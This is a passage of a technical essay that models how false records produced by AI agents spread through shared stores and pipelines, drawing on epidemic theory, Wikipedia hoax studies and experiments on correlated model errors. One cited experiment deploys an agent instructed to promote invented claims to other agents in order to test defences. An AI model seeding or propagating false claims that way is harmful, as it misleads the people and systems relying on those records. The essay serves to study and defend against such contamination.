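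Even a weak link from the end of the pipeline back to the start creates a threshold above which contamination grows. Suppose the first agent occasionally takes information from the final documents. Each seed produces 32 false records at the last stage, so contamination grows if more than one in 32 of these (about 3 per cent) leads to a new false record at the first stage. If one in 20 does, each round through the pipeline starts 1.6 new rounds on average, and the total number of false records no longer has a limit.

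## How do retention time and correction change the total?

People can correct a false claim in four ways, each of which lowers T, q or w in the formula R = λTqw:

- *Deleting or fixing the record* shortens the retention time T. In the supplier case, someone might compare the database with the original certificates every month.
- *Rejecting the claim on reading it* lowers the adoption probability q. The second agent might open the certificate before listing the supplier as certified.
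- *Checking before storing a new record* lowers the write-back fraction w. The head of purchasing still reads the wrong report, but it doesn't go into the shared folder.
- *Recalling copies* shortens T for the records connected to one that somebody has already found to be false. After fixing the database entry, the company looks for every report that used it.

Halving T, q or w in the invented system reduces R from 0.8 to 0.4 in each case, but the daily totals differ:

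| Change | Direct decisions per false record | R | Contaminated decisions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.8 | 2,000 |
| T halved | 2 | 0.4 | 333 |
| q halved | 2 | 0.4 | 333 |
| w halved | 4 | 0.4 | 667 |
| w and the number of seeds halved | 4 | 0.4 | 333 |

Halving w helps less because a check that applies only to copies leaves each existing record as misleading as before. If the check also covers the AI system's original outputs, it stops half the seeds too, and the total falls to 333.

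Halving T and halving q lead to the same total at different speeds. If consumers become twice as careful, which halves q, the existing false records mislead them half as often, so the daily number drops at once from 2,000 to 1,000 and then declines slowly. If the organisation deletes records twice as fast, which halves T, the number is still 2,000 on the first day but then declines more quickly. The two daily numbers are about equal after a month.

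### The share that must be caught

Suppose that consumers catch a share c of the false claims they would otherwise have adopted. The adoption probability becomes q(1 − c) and the reproduction number becomes R(1 − c). Contamination stops growing when this is below 1, or

c > 1 − 1/R.

Consumers must therefore catch more than 20 per cent of adoptions if R is 1.25, 50 per cent if R is 2 and 75 per cent if R is 4. The same condition applies if a checker blocks a share c of new copies or faster deletion prevents a share c of readings.

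Catching slightly more than the critical share of adoptions stops the growth but leaves a very large total. If records in the invented system last 31.25 days, R is 1.25. If consumers then catch 21 per cent of adoptions, the system eventually settles at 39,500 contaminated decisions a day. It settles at 7,500 if they catch 25 per cent and at 1,500 if they catch 40 per cent.

Several weak checks can together bring R below 1. If R starts at 2, readers catch 30 per cent of adoptions, and a storage check blocks 30 per cent of the remaining copies, R falls to 2 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.98. This assumes that the storage check is as effective on claims that readers missed as on other claims. If both miss the same well-worded claims, R falls by less.

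The critical share also has to hold for each claim, not just on average. Suppose that consumers always recognise half of all false claims and never recognise the other half. They catch 50 per cent of adoptions at first, but copies of an unrecognised claim also go unrecognised, so those chains continue with R = 2. Recognition therefore only halves the number of seeds that can spread, which above the threshold delays contamination but does not prevent it.

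### A few records that last very long

The reproduction number depends on the average retention time, but a small minority of records can determine that average. Suppose that 99 per cent of false records last one day and 1 per cent last 1,000 days. The mean is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99 days,

and the long-lasting 1 per cent account for 10 of these 10.99 days. If consumers read old and new records equally often, that 1 per cent supplies about 91 per cent of all expected reuse.

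Suppose 99 per cent of false records last one day and 1 per cent last 1,000 days, with the other values of the invented system unchanged. A one-day record produces 0.04 new false records on average, and a 1,000-day record produces 40. The average across all false records, R, is therefore 0.44, and the long-run total is about 390 contaminated decisions a day. Correcting the short-lived records in half a day would reduce that total only to about 360, while deleting every record after 100 days would reduce it to 43. If consumers read each record 1.25 times a day, R would be 1.1 and contamination would grow, even with most false records lasting only a day.

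An organisation could easily miss the effect of long-lasting errors. In its first year, its correction log would contain only errors that lasted one day, and anyone who calculated R from the log would get 0.04 instead of 0.44. By contrast, if an auditor sampled the false records available at one moment after the system had been running for several years, about 91 per cent of them would be the long-lasting kind. If nobody deleted anything from the store, the log would be empty and T would keep rising as the store aged.

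### How long errors survive on Wikipedia

Wikipedia keeps its edit history, so researchers can measure how long errors last there. In *Disinformation on the Web*, Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) studied 21,218 hoaxes, which were whole articles about invented people, things or events. Trusted editors had looked at each article soon after its creation, and an editor later flagged it as a hoax and the community deleted it. Kumar, West and Leskovec measured survival time from the first look to the flag.

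Editors flagged 90 per cent of the hoaxes within an hour, 92 per cent within a day and 96 per cent within a month, but 1 per cent lasted more than a year. The 4 per cent that lasted more than a month therefore account for at least about 70 per cent of the total time hoaxes were online.

The longer a hoax survived, the less likely it was to be removed. Only 8 per cent survived the first day, but half of these survived at least another month and 18 per cent at least another year. The growth rates and waiting times in the invented system depend on a constant daily chance of removal, an assumption that clearly fails here because people remove the easily recognised hoaxes first and leave the ones they don't recognise.

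The longest-lasting hoaxes collected more page views in total, though somewhat fewer per day. Kumar and colleagues counted views for the 1,175 hoaxes that lasted at least a week and found a median of 3 a day. Of these hoaxes, 375 had more than 1,000 views and 24 had more than 10,000. The study could include only hoaxes that someone eventually found, so it probably understates how long hoaxes last. It also leaves out single false sentences in otherwise correct articles, which are closer to the supplier's wrong date.

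Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007), in *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, did cover damage within articles, and measured it in views instead of days. They searched the edit history from 2002 to 2006 for edits that restored an earlier version and had comments suggesting that the editor was repairing damage. They then estimated how often people had viewed each damaged version by adjusting 2007 article traffic to earlier dates. They found 2.1 million incidents and estimated 188 million damaged views, or about 90 per incident. The typical incident had far fewer views. Editors repaired 42 per cent of incidents within one estimated view, while 11 per cent lasted beyond 100 views and 0.75 per cent beyond 1,000.

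These figures are rough. Three people judged a sample of versions that editors had later undone. Of the versions that the method labelled as damaged, 77 per cent were, and it found 62 per cent of the damaged ones. It did worst at the extreme end, where most of the apparent incidents with over 100,000 views were classification errors. Most damage was easy to see. The judges found nonsense in 53 per cent of the damaged sequences they examined and misinformation in 20 per cent. Plausible misinformation, such as a false date, would probably last longer than nonsense.

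A high reuse rate λ doesn't guarantee a short retention time T, since readers who notice an error may not be able or willing to fix it. Priedhorsky and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how often people viewed an article and how often they edited it. The article "Message" stayed blank for 35 hours and about 120,000 views after someone deleted all its text.

### When agents remember a correction

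An agent that has found a claim to be false may keep the evidence and reject the claim the next time. Niu and colleagues include this in their model of a single false claim by giving each agent one of four states:

- *Susceptible*: the agent is not working with the claim and holds no correction.
- *Exposed*: it has received the claim but hasn't repeated it.
- *Spreading*: it uses the claim or passes it on as true.
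- *Corrected*: it rejects the claim and still has the evidence against it.

A susceptible agent becomes exposed when a spreading agent sends it the claim. An exposed agent either adopts the claim at rate σ and starts spreading it, or rejects it at rate ν and becomes corrected. A spreading agent corrects itself at rate γ. A susceptible agent can also become corrected before it receives the claim, by verifying the facts at rate u. A corrected agent becomes susceptible again at rate ω, perhaps when it summarises its notes or starts a new session.

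Niu and colleagues allow every agent to have different rates. If all agents are alike and each spreading agent exposes β others a day, their result simplifies to

R = β/γ × σ/(σ + ν) × ω/(u + ω).

The first factor is the number of agents that one spreading agent exposes before it corrects itself. The second is the share of exposed agents that adopt the claim. The third is the share of agents that hold no correction when the claim first appears. The balance between agents that verify the facts and agents that forget them determines this third share.

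Suppose that a spreading agent exposes 2 others a day for 2 days on average, that half of the exposed agents adopt the claim, and that nobody verifies anything in advance. R is then 4 × 0.5 × 1 = 2. These invented rates show the effect of each change:

| Change | R |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Spreading agents correct themselves twice as fast | 1 |
| Exposed agents reject the claim at twice the rate | 1.33 |
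| Agents verify every 10 days and remember for 10 days | 1 |
| Agents verify every 10 days and remember for 5 days | 1.33 |
| Agents verify every 10 days and remember for 1 day | 1.82 |

Rejection competes with adoption, so doubling the rejection rate doesn't halve R; a third of exposed agents still adopt the claim first. Verifying a claim in advance helps little if agents soon forget the result. If they remember it for one day instead of ten, they would have to verify the claim every day to keep R at 1.

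If nobody verifies in advance, forgetting does not affect the threshold, because no agent holds a correction when the claim arrives. But forgetting can let a claim circulate indefinitely, whereas with permanent corrections it eventually dies out for lack of agents to mislead. Suppose exposed agents in the example with R = 2 take half a day on average to decide. In the equations' steady state, 4 per cent of agents are spreading the claim at any time if corrections last ten days, and 20 per cent if they last one day.

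The model has no shared store, so only agents currently spreading the claim can pass it on. In the supplier case, the database entry would keep exposing other agents after the agent that wrote it had been corrected. A company using this model for its agents would have to count the entry as a separate spreader with its own correction rate.

### Recalling copies

A recall has to catch up with existing copies while consumers are making new ones. For example, in a single line of copies where each record leads to the next after 5 days, an error discovered on day 20 has just reached the fourth generation. If each step of the recall takes 2 days, it removes the sixth generation 12 days after the discovery, before anyone copies it. If each step takes 4 days, the recall needs 64 days and catches up only at the sixteenth generation. If each step takes 5 days or more, it never catches up.

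Epidemiologists study the same problem in contact tracing, where health workers ask an infected person whom they have met and then look for those people. Müller and Koopmann (2016), in *The effect of delay on contact tracing*, added tracing to a branching process. When a case comes to light, tracing finds each infected contact with some probability, but only after a delay, and it achieves nothing if the contact is no longer infectious by then. For a fixed delay d, mean infectious period T and a small chance p of finding each contact, the reproduction number falls from R to about

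R − ½ × p × s × R(R + 1) × e^(−d/T),

where s is the share of cases that come to light and trigger tracing when their infectious period ends. The benefit thus depends on the ratio of the delay to the infectious period. For records with T = 50 days and R = 2, suppose that 90 per cent of removals trigger a recall and that the recall finds one in five of the connected records:

| Delay of the recall | R with recall |
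|---|---|
| None | 1.46 |
| 5 days | 1.51 |
| 25 days | 1.67 |
| 50 days | 1.80 |
| 100 days | 1.93 |

A delay of a few days hardly matters here, but a delay of several months makes the recall almost useless. If records lasted only 5 days, a 5-day delay would do as much harm as the 50-day delay in the table.

None of these recalls finds enough of the connected records to bring R below 1. *Recursive tracing* follows the contacts of each traced person in turn. *Contact Tracing & Super-Spreaders in the Branching-Process Model* (2020) gives 1 − 1/R as the critical chance of finding each contact this way if every infected person eventually develops symptoms. This is the same share that readers have to catch. With R = 2, a recall would therefore have to find more than half of the connected records even if someone eventually discovered every error. An organisation can hardly do this unless it notes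 where each record got its information.

Tracing can go from a record to its copies or from a copy back to its source. In Müller and Koopmann's approximation with R = 2, tracing back to the source provides two thirds of the benefit, because a record can be found through its one source or through any of its copies, and it has two copies on average. A company that discovers a wrong date in a purchasing report should therefore correct the database entry it came from as well as any later reports.

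It also helps if new records can't be copied immediately. *Stochastic epidemic models featuring contact tracing with delays* (Ball, Knock and O'Neill, 2015) includes a latent period, during which an infected person cannot yet infect others. Anyone traced during this period infects nobody. The counterpart for records would be a wait between writing a report and making it searchable. If reports waited two days and a recall took one, the recall could remove some of them before anyone had read them. Müller and Koopmann describe this as a race, and show that a tracing delay equal to the latent period does not weaken tracing from a case to the people it infected.

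Some copies can't be recalled. Kumar and colleagues mention "Jar'Edo Wens", an invented Aboriginal god with his own Wikipedia article. Before the hoax was discovered in March 2015, a nonfiction book had listed him as a real god. Wikipedia's editors could delete the article but not the page in the book, just as a journal that retracts a clinical trial can't remove it from the reviews that have already used it.

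### Correction before and after a claim spreads

In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) reported experiments on what they call the Mandela effect, a false memory that many people share. They wrote 540 false claims about things that don't exist, such as a Xiaomi wristband called the Smart Band Rowan. In the main tests, one agent had instructions to promote the claim and five "honest" agents judged it. In each of ten rounds, every agent searched a simulated web, read messages from its neighbours and consulted its own notes. Honest agents that accepted the claim published an article that others could find.

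When the researchers simply asked ten models about the claims, the acceptance rate was between 0 and 9 per cent. After ten rounds of interaction, between 34 and 96 per cent of honest agents accepted the claims, depending on the model and on who could message whom.

When the researchers withdrew the promoting agent after round 4 but left its articles online, acceptance barely changed. With two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, acceptance five rounds later was within 0.8 percentage points of its level at round 5. The stored articles were probably the main reason. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, acceptance was 85 per cent when agents had only web search, 28 per cent with only conversation, and 7 per cent with only their notes.

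Copying contributed little to this persistence, so it is not evidence that R is above 1. When honest agents were not allowed to publish, 83 per cent still accepted the claims, compared with 84 per cent when they could. The promoting agent's own articles were enough to produce this level of acceptance. In terms of the formula, the experiment combines a high adoption probability with a store that keeps every article, which can contaminate many decisions even if nobody writes a copy.

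Yu and colleagues then compared four defences, again with Qwen3-8B and with the promoting agent gone after round 4:

| Defence | When it applied | Honest agents accepting the claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.4% |
| Reminder to judge independently and assess sources | From the start | 79.7% |
| "Official source" label on the original web pages | From the start | 83.4% |
| Article refuting the claim | After round 5 | 57.1% |
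| Notice to every agent that the claim is false | After round 5 | 27.8% |

All four defences are meant to lower q by making agents reject the claim. None removes the false articles. The label had little chance of working, because the original pages didn't mention the invented product and gave no reason to doubt it. The notice reduced acceptance by about two thirds, and the refuting article reduced it by about one third. If q fell by the same proportions and nothing else changed, the notice could bring R below the threshold from a starting value of up to about 3, and the article from up to about 1.5. These limits are rough because acceptance after ten rounds is not the same as the chance of adopting a claim on one reading. Other models may also respond differently to the same defences.

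The two early defences were general advice, while the two late ones named the claim and disputed it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of being specific. The results therefore don't show that it is better to wait until a claim has spread. Nobody can refute a particular claim before knowing that it exists, so general precautions still have a role even if they are weak. An experiment could test timing alone by sending the same notice to one group before the first round and to another after the fifth.

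## What changes when a few records are reused far more than the rest?

Suppose two systems both have R = 0.8. In the first, all false records have about the same number of readers, and most are copied once or not at all. In the second, 99 false records in 100 sit in folders that nobody opens, and the other one goes into a briefing that 80 later documents copy. The average chain contains five false records in both systems. But in the second system, 99 chains in 100 contain only the original false record, and the remaining one contains about 400 on average.

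### The offspring distribution

A false record's *offspring distribution* gives the probabilities that it leaves no copies, one copy, two copies and so on. Its mean, R, determines the average size of a chain. The rest of the distribution determines how much chains differ and, when R is above 1, how many of them keep growing instead of dying out.

During the SARS outbreak of 2003, a few patients each infected a large number of other people, which epidemiologists call *superspreading*. To model it, Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and colleagues (2005), in *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, gave every infected person an individual reproduction number, the number of people this person would infect on average. The counterpart for records might be 20 for an entry on a company's start page and 0.01 for a note in an old project folder. If these individual numbers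 follow a gamma distribution (a family of curves for positive quantities that can be narrow or very lopsided) and chance does the rest, the number of copies follows a *negative binomial distribution*. Its variance is

σ² = R + R²/k,

where k is the *dispersion parameter*. A smaller k means more uneven spread. When k is very large, all records have the same prospects and the distribution is Poisson. When k is 1, it is the geometric distribution, which the invented system produces if a record has the same chance of removal every day.

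Transmission of real diseases can be far more uneven than that. *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants* gives estimates of k of 0.16 for SARS and 0.26 for the related disease MERS. For COVID-19, *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* gives about 0.1, which suggests roughly 10 per cent of patients caused 80 per cent of infections. If the invented system had k = 0.1 with R still at 0.8, 80 per cent of its false records would leave no copy, and the 4 per cent that left six or more would account for 60 per cent of all copies.

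### Fewer takeoffs, but larger ones

The equation for the chance of extinction, x = f(x), works for any offspring distribution. For the negative binomial, the generating function is

f(x) = (1 + (R/k)(1 − x))⁻ᵏ.

With R = 1.25, the three cases compare as follows:

| R = 1.25 | Poisson | Geometric (k = 1) | k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False records that leave no copy | 29% | 44% | 77% |
| Chance that a seed takes off | 37% | 20% | 4% |
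| Average size of generation 20 in chains that take off | 230 | 430 | 2,200 |

In all three cases, a seed produces an average of 1.25²⁰, or about 87, false records in generation 20. When fewer seeds have chains that survive that long, the surviving chains must therefore be larger on average. Uneven reuse thus makes most seeds harmless and a few very damaging.

How much protection this gives depends on the number of seeds. In a small system with one seed a month, the first takeoff would come after about 3 months on average with Poisson offspring, and after about 26 months with k = 0.1. With 100 seeds a day and k = 0.1, about four would still take off every day.

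### Forecasts below the threshold

Below the threshold, every chain ends, but uneven reuse makes its size harder to predict. A chain consists of the seed and one smaller chain for each copy of the seed. Its variance, V, therefore has two sources. The smaller chains vary in size, which contributes RV, and the number of them varies, which contributes σ² times the square of their average size. Hence V = RV + σ²/(1 − R)², and solving for V gives

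V = σ²/(1 − R)³.

With R = 0.8, the denominator is 0.008. Poisson offspring counts have a variance of 0.8, so V is 100 and the standard deviation is 10 records, twice the mean of 5. Geometric offspring counts have a variance of 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44, which gives a standard deviation of about 13 records.

| R = 0.8 | Poisson | Geometric (k = 1) | k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean chain size | 5 | 5 | 5 |
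| Standard deviation | 10 | 13 | 30 |
| Chains that stop at the seed | 45% | 56% | 80% |
| Chains with more than five records | 21% | 17% | 9% |
| Seeds needed for a standard deviation of 10% in the total | 400 | 720 | 3,600 |

The mean is a good forecast for a system with many independent seeds, because large and small chains average out. The invented system adds 36,500 seeds a year, which lead to an average of 182,500 false records. Even with k = 0.1, the standard deviation of that total is only about 3 per cent of the mean.

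The same forecast is nearly useless for a department with ten seeds a year. It predicts 50 false records, but with k = 0.1 the standard deviation is 95. In about one year in nine, none of the ten seeds would be copied, and the department might conclude that its checks were working. In another year, one widely read seed could produce several hundred copies even if the error rate, the checks and R stayed the same.

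Epidemiologists have to judge whether such a large chain means that a virus has become more contagious. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution*, analysed monkeypox cases from the early 1980s in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo, and estimated R at 0.30 and k at about 0.36. With these values, there is a 95 per cent chance that the largest of 100 chains has fewer than 17 cases. When they assumed more even transmission, the limit fell to 10. Investigators who ignored superspreading would therefore treat a chain of 12 cases as a sign of greater contagiousness, when it might be due to chance.

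### How uneven is reuse in AI systems?

Several researchers have counted how often AI systems retrieve the same documents, mostly to make the systems faster. *ContextPilot* (2025) covers three datasets for testing systems that look up documents before answering. The most popular fifth of documents accounted for 79 per cent of retrievals in one dataset, 57 per cent in another and 50 per cent in the third. If reading rates followed a gamma distribution, these shares would correspond to k of about 0.25, 0.7 and 1.2.

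This conversion is rough. Chance alone makes some documents look more popular than others, so the underlying rates are somewhat more even than the counts. But the number of copies also depends on how long a record lasts and how convincing it is, and variation in either would make copying more uneven than reading. The counts also come from test questions, which may concentrate on different documents than real users' questions do.

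In *RAGPulse*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) released 7,106 requests that real users made in one week to a question-answering system at a Chinese university. The system has served more than 40,000 students and staff. It used a small set of passages to answer many different questions and rarely used most of the others. Requests that arrived close together also tended to draw on the same passages. If someone enters a wrong deadline in one of the heavily used passages, many students may read it within days, before anyone corrects it.

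The method of retrieval affects how uneven reuse becomes. Song and Cai (2026), in *Heavy-Tailed Memory Traces in Long-Horizon Language Agents*, counted how often agents returned to the same stored states. Even agents that moved at random concentrated on a few states, and agents did so more strongly when a language model chose where to go. The agents also made more prediction errors about states they rarely retrieved. If false records likewise appear mainly in places that few consumers visit, they have fewer readers on average than records overall, and calculating R from the overall reuse rate λ will overestimate it.

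The available counts for AI search engines are mostly for websites. According to *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), the 20 most frequently cited news sources received 67 per cent of all news citations from OpenAI's models, 32 per cent from Google's and 29 per cent from Perplexity's. However, *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that Gemini and Grok spread their citations more evenly across websites than traditional search engines did, even though AI search engines cited fewer pages per answer (4.3 against 10.3).

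A website is also much larger than a record. The citations in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) include 520 links to Reddit, and a false claim in one Reddit thread doesn't affect the others. We therefore can't get k for individual false claims from figures for websites. Those figures do show which sites would give a false claim many readers, and the sites differ between search engines. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), which covers 17,211 citations, found that each platform favored different sources. If a company's agents all use the same default search engine, they may all rely on a false page that agents elsewhere never see.

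A retrieval log doesn't list records that nobody retrieved, so anyone who estimates k from the log has to add them. Leaving them out can greatly raise the estimate. In *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology*, estimates of k were about ten times as high when the calculation left out patients at the ends of the recorded chains, who had no known onward infections.

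An organisation can look up which of its records people and agents read most, and check those first. This gives it an advantage over epidemiologists. Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and Getz point out that the SARS superspreaders had no obvious traits by which doctors could have recognised them in advance.

### Records that absorb much and feed much

Uneven reuse leaves the threshold at R = 1, but it can make R higher than an estimate based on the average number of readers. This happens when documents that draw on many sources also have many readers, because they have more chances to pick up a false claim and then pass it to more readers.

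Suppose a company keeps many documents that staff and agents constantly update from one another. Nine in ten are short notes, each drawing on one other document and supplying one. The rest are summaries, each drawing on ten documents and supplying ten. In network terms, the notes have *degree* 1 and the summaries have degree 10. When a document contains a false claim, each document that draws on it copies the claim with probability q = 0.4. The updated document is itself a record, so write-back is certain.

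A document supplies (9 × 1 + 10)/10 = 1.9 others on average. Multiplying by 0.4 gives 0.76, which suggests that every chain dies out. But of the 19 links that lead into each group of ten documents, 10 lead to the summary. The next document to pick up the claim is therefore the summary with probability 10/19, and on average it supplies

10/19 × 10 + 9/19 × 1 = 5.74 documents.

The reproduction number is 0.4 × 5.74, or about 2.3, so contamination grows.

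Tanimoto (2011), in *Epidemic thresholds in directed complex networks*, derives the general rule. If a document draws on *a* others and supplies *b* others, then

R = q × mean of *ab* / mean of *b*.

When *a* and *b* are unrelated, this reduces to q times the average number of documents supplied, which would be 0.76 in the example, so a document doesn't raise R merely by being widely read. When *a* and *b* are equal, as they are here, R is q times the average squared degree divided by the average degree, or 0.4 × 10.9/1.9. A few documents with high degree can dominate the average square. R may therefore keep rising as a store grows and its largest summaries draw on more documents, even if the average degree stays the same.

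The figure of 2.3 assumes *random mixing*, meaning that where a link leads doesn't depend on where it starts. Real documents may be linked differently. If summaries mostly supplied notes, and notes supplied only summaries, R would be about 1.4. If summaries supplied only other summaries, R would be 4, although a false claim in a note would then never reach a summary. Without random mixing, R is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of links between documents of each degree, which *Epidemic spreading in complex networks with degree correlations* uses for epidemics. R is above the threshold in all these arrangements, even though the plain average of 0.76 is below it.

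Two-way links lower R somewhat. If two agents read each other's notes, the agent that passed on a false claim already holds it, so the link back to that agent can't produce a new case. Subtracting this link from the 5.74 leaves 4.74, which lowers R to about 1.9.

Shared agent memories can come close to the example when agents combine many experiences into general lessons and consult them in later tasks, because each lesson then has many sources and many uses. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that today's models don't reliably turn past episodes into lessons that remain useful. In one test, agents that could choose between keeping, deleting and merging memories mostly kept the original episodes, and did better than agents that had to merge them. The test measured the agents' performance rather than the spread of false claims, but it suggests that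 merging can itself introduce false claims into heavily used records.

In the university's question-answering system, by contrast, popular passages supply many answers, but they come from documents that staff submit or that a program collects from department websites. As long as nobody puts the system's answers back into those documents, R is zero. If departments began to write their web pages with the system's help, its errors could enter the same popular pages that supply its answers.

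## When does the branching model give the wrong answer?

A branching process can represent uneven reuse and pipelines of fixed depth, but it assumes that each false record spreads independently of the others, which is often untrue in practice. Two copies of a false date may compete for the same reader, in which case the model overestimates contamination. They may also confirm each other and convince a reader who would have doubted either one alone, in which case the model underestimates it.

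### Readers and documents run out

Suppose an outdated safety limit could appear in any of 10,000 maintenance documents, and each document that contains it passes it on to two others on average, picked at random. R is 2 at first. Once a tenth of the documents contain the wrong limit, a tenth of the attempts to pass it on reach documents that already have it, and each wrong document produces only 1.8 new ones. Epidemiologists call this slowdown *saturation*. For a chain that grows at the average rate, the two calculations compare as follows:

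| Generations after the seed | Wrong documents, unlimited branching | Wrong documents, 10,000 in total |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 511 | 490 |
| 10 | 2,047 | 1,690 |
| 12 | 8,191 | 4,370 |
| 14 | 32,767 | 6,880 |
| In the end | no limit | 7,970 |

The last figure is the epidemic's *final size*. Let z be the share of documents that eventually contain the wrong limit. Any one wrong document misses a given document with probability 1 − R/10,000. A document stays correct only if all 10,000z wrong ones miss it, which has a probability of about e^(−Rz). Since a share 1 − z of the documents stays correct,

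1 − z = e^(−Rz).

The solution is about 80 per cent when R is 2 and 37 per cent when R is 1.25. If people correct documents but those documents can pick up the wrong limit again, contamination settles at the level where each wrong document leads to one new wrong document. At that level R(1 − x) = 1, where x is the share of documents that are wrong at any moment. When R is 2, half of the documents are wrong.

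Saturation applies to each claim separately. A supplier's certification date may matter to only 40 documents, so a chain of copies slows down after about a dozen, even in a company that makes millions of decisions. The threshold stays at R = 1 because nearly every document is still free of the claim when the seed appears.

Repeated exposure can also lower R. In the invented system, ten readings of a false record lead to 0.8 new false records on average. If one buyer does all ten readings and keeps all her notes on the supplier in a single file, she can create at most one new false record, with probability 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57 per cent. R then falls from 0.8 to 0.57, and the average total for one seed falls from 20 contaminated decisions to about 9.

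### Decisions that draw on many records

Suppose 0.1 per cent of the records in a store are false, and an agent reads 50 records for each report and trusts them all. The chance that all 50 are true is 0.999⁵⁰, or 95.1 per cent. About 4.9 per cent of the reports therefore rely on at least one false record, which is almost fifty times the share of records that are false.

A branching model adds up the reports that each false record contaminates, so it counts a report twice if the report relies on two false records. If each report relies on 50 records and 0.1 per cent of records are false, the sum is 5 per cent of reports, which is slightly too high. The overestimate grows as false records become more common. If 1 per cent of records are false, the sum is 50 per cent, but the correct figure is 39 per cent. If 5 per cent are false, the sum is an impossible 250 per cent, and the correct figure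 is 92 per cent.

These figures assume that the 50 records are selected at random. But a buyer who searches for a supplier is likely to find the false database entry together with the reports that copied it. If consumers always retrieved false records in groups of five, each report would draw on ten groups, and only 1 per cent of reports would be affected instead of 4.9 per cent. Adding up the five records' effects would count each of those reports five times. It would also overestimate R, since a report that repeats a false date from five sources adds only one new false record.

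### Mistakes with a common cause

A thousand agents that run on the same model may all misread the same kind of certificate. Their false records arrive together instead of one by one. This doesn't change the average total as long as the resulting chains don't affect one another. If the invented system added 3,000 seeds on one day of each month and none on the others, it would still average 2,000 contaminated decisions a day in the long run. But a one-week trial would miss the bad day about three times in four.

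Common causes also weaken checks, because another copy of the same model may make the same mistake. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often agents in a prediction market were wrong about the same questions. The errors of two agents with the same model had a correlation of 0.68 on average, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. When N errors all have correlation ρ with one another, averaging them is only as useful as averaging

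N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten copies are therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and no number of copies is worth more than 1/0.68, or about 1.5. The market of ten honest copies was right in 68 per cent of cases, no better than the 70 per cent that a single agent achieved.

How well a checker catches false records depends on how often it is wrong when the author was wrong. If the checker is a second copy of the author, with an error rate of 30 per cent and an error correlation of 0.68, it repeats 0.3 + 0.68 × 0.7, or 78 per cent, of the author's mistakes on yes-or-no questions. If contamination starts with R = 2, a checker that missed 30 per cent of false claims would reduce R to 0.6, but one that missed 78 per cent would reduce it only to about 1.55, well above the threshold of 1.

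Using models from different companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions whose outcomes were known, and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 in their errors. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. The measure can also exaggerate shared flaws, because it subtracts the same outcome from every forecast. For example, two forecasters who both give a coin toss a 50 per cent chance of heads will always have the same error, even though neither forecast is flawed.

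*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the broader objection that models agree "too much" only relative to how much agreement we would expect from independent ones. Suppose every model answers the easy half of the questions correctly and has a 40 per cent chance of getting each of the rest right. Two such models are each right 70 per cent of the time. If every question were equally hard, they would both be right or both be wrong on 58 per cent of questions, but here they do so on 76 per cent, although neither model's answers influence the other's. This objection matters less for contamination than for blaming the agreement on similar training, because a checker that fails on the same hard questions lets the same false records through, whatever the reason.

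*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from random guessing among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when from different companies. A developer who switches to a better model may therefore get fewer seeds, but other good models may miss a larger share of those that remain.

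A branching model with a fixed adoption probability q will be too optimistic if consumers take such agreement as confirmation.

### When false records reinforce one another

*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly adoption depends on the number of false records. In the main experiments, an agent started with a store of ten records about one figure for an invented company. Some records gave a false value that differed from the true one by a single digit. At each of 150 steps, the agent received eight records picked at random, answered a plain question about the figure, and added its answer to the store. No records were deleted.

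The *copy function* gives the probability that the agent writes a false value when a certain share of the retrieved records is false. Four of the five models in the main runs had these values:

| False records among the eight | Gemma 3 27B | Granite 4.1 8B | Ministral 8B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| 4 | 3% | 27% | 21% | 21% |
| 6 | 10% | 59% | 71% | 52% |
| 7 | 93% | 86% | 86% | 91% |
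| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A branching model assumes that each false record has its own independent chance of misleading the agent. Under that assumption, a 5 per cent chance with one record would rise to only about 34 per cent with eight. Measuring q with single false records would therefore greatly underestimate the danger of a claim that already has many copies. Measuring it in a heavily contaminated store would overestimate the danger of a new seed.

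#### The critical value

While false records are rare, a simple calculation shows whether their share of the store will grow. Let f be that share and k the number of records the agent retrieves. The chance that one of them is false is about kf, and the agent then copies it with probability γ. A new record is therefore false with probability kfγ. The share of false records grows if this is larger than f, which means

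γ > 1/k.

With k = 8, the critical value is 12.5 per cent. All four models in the table are below that value when one record in eight is false, so their stores should become cleaner on average.

This condition concerns the share of false records rather than their number. If γ is 5 per cent, then kγ is 0.4, and the number of false records grows by 0.4 per cent whenever the store grows by 1 per cent. When the store has grown from 100 to 1,600 records, the number of false records has tripled, but their share has fallen by four fifths. The formula R = λTqw would be misleading here. Because nothing is deleted, T has no limit, so a constant λ would make R infinite. In fact, the agent reads each record less and less often as the store grows.

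#### Nearly clean or nearly all false

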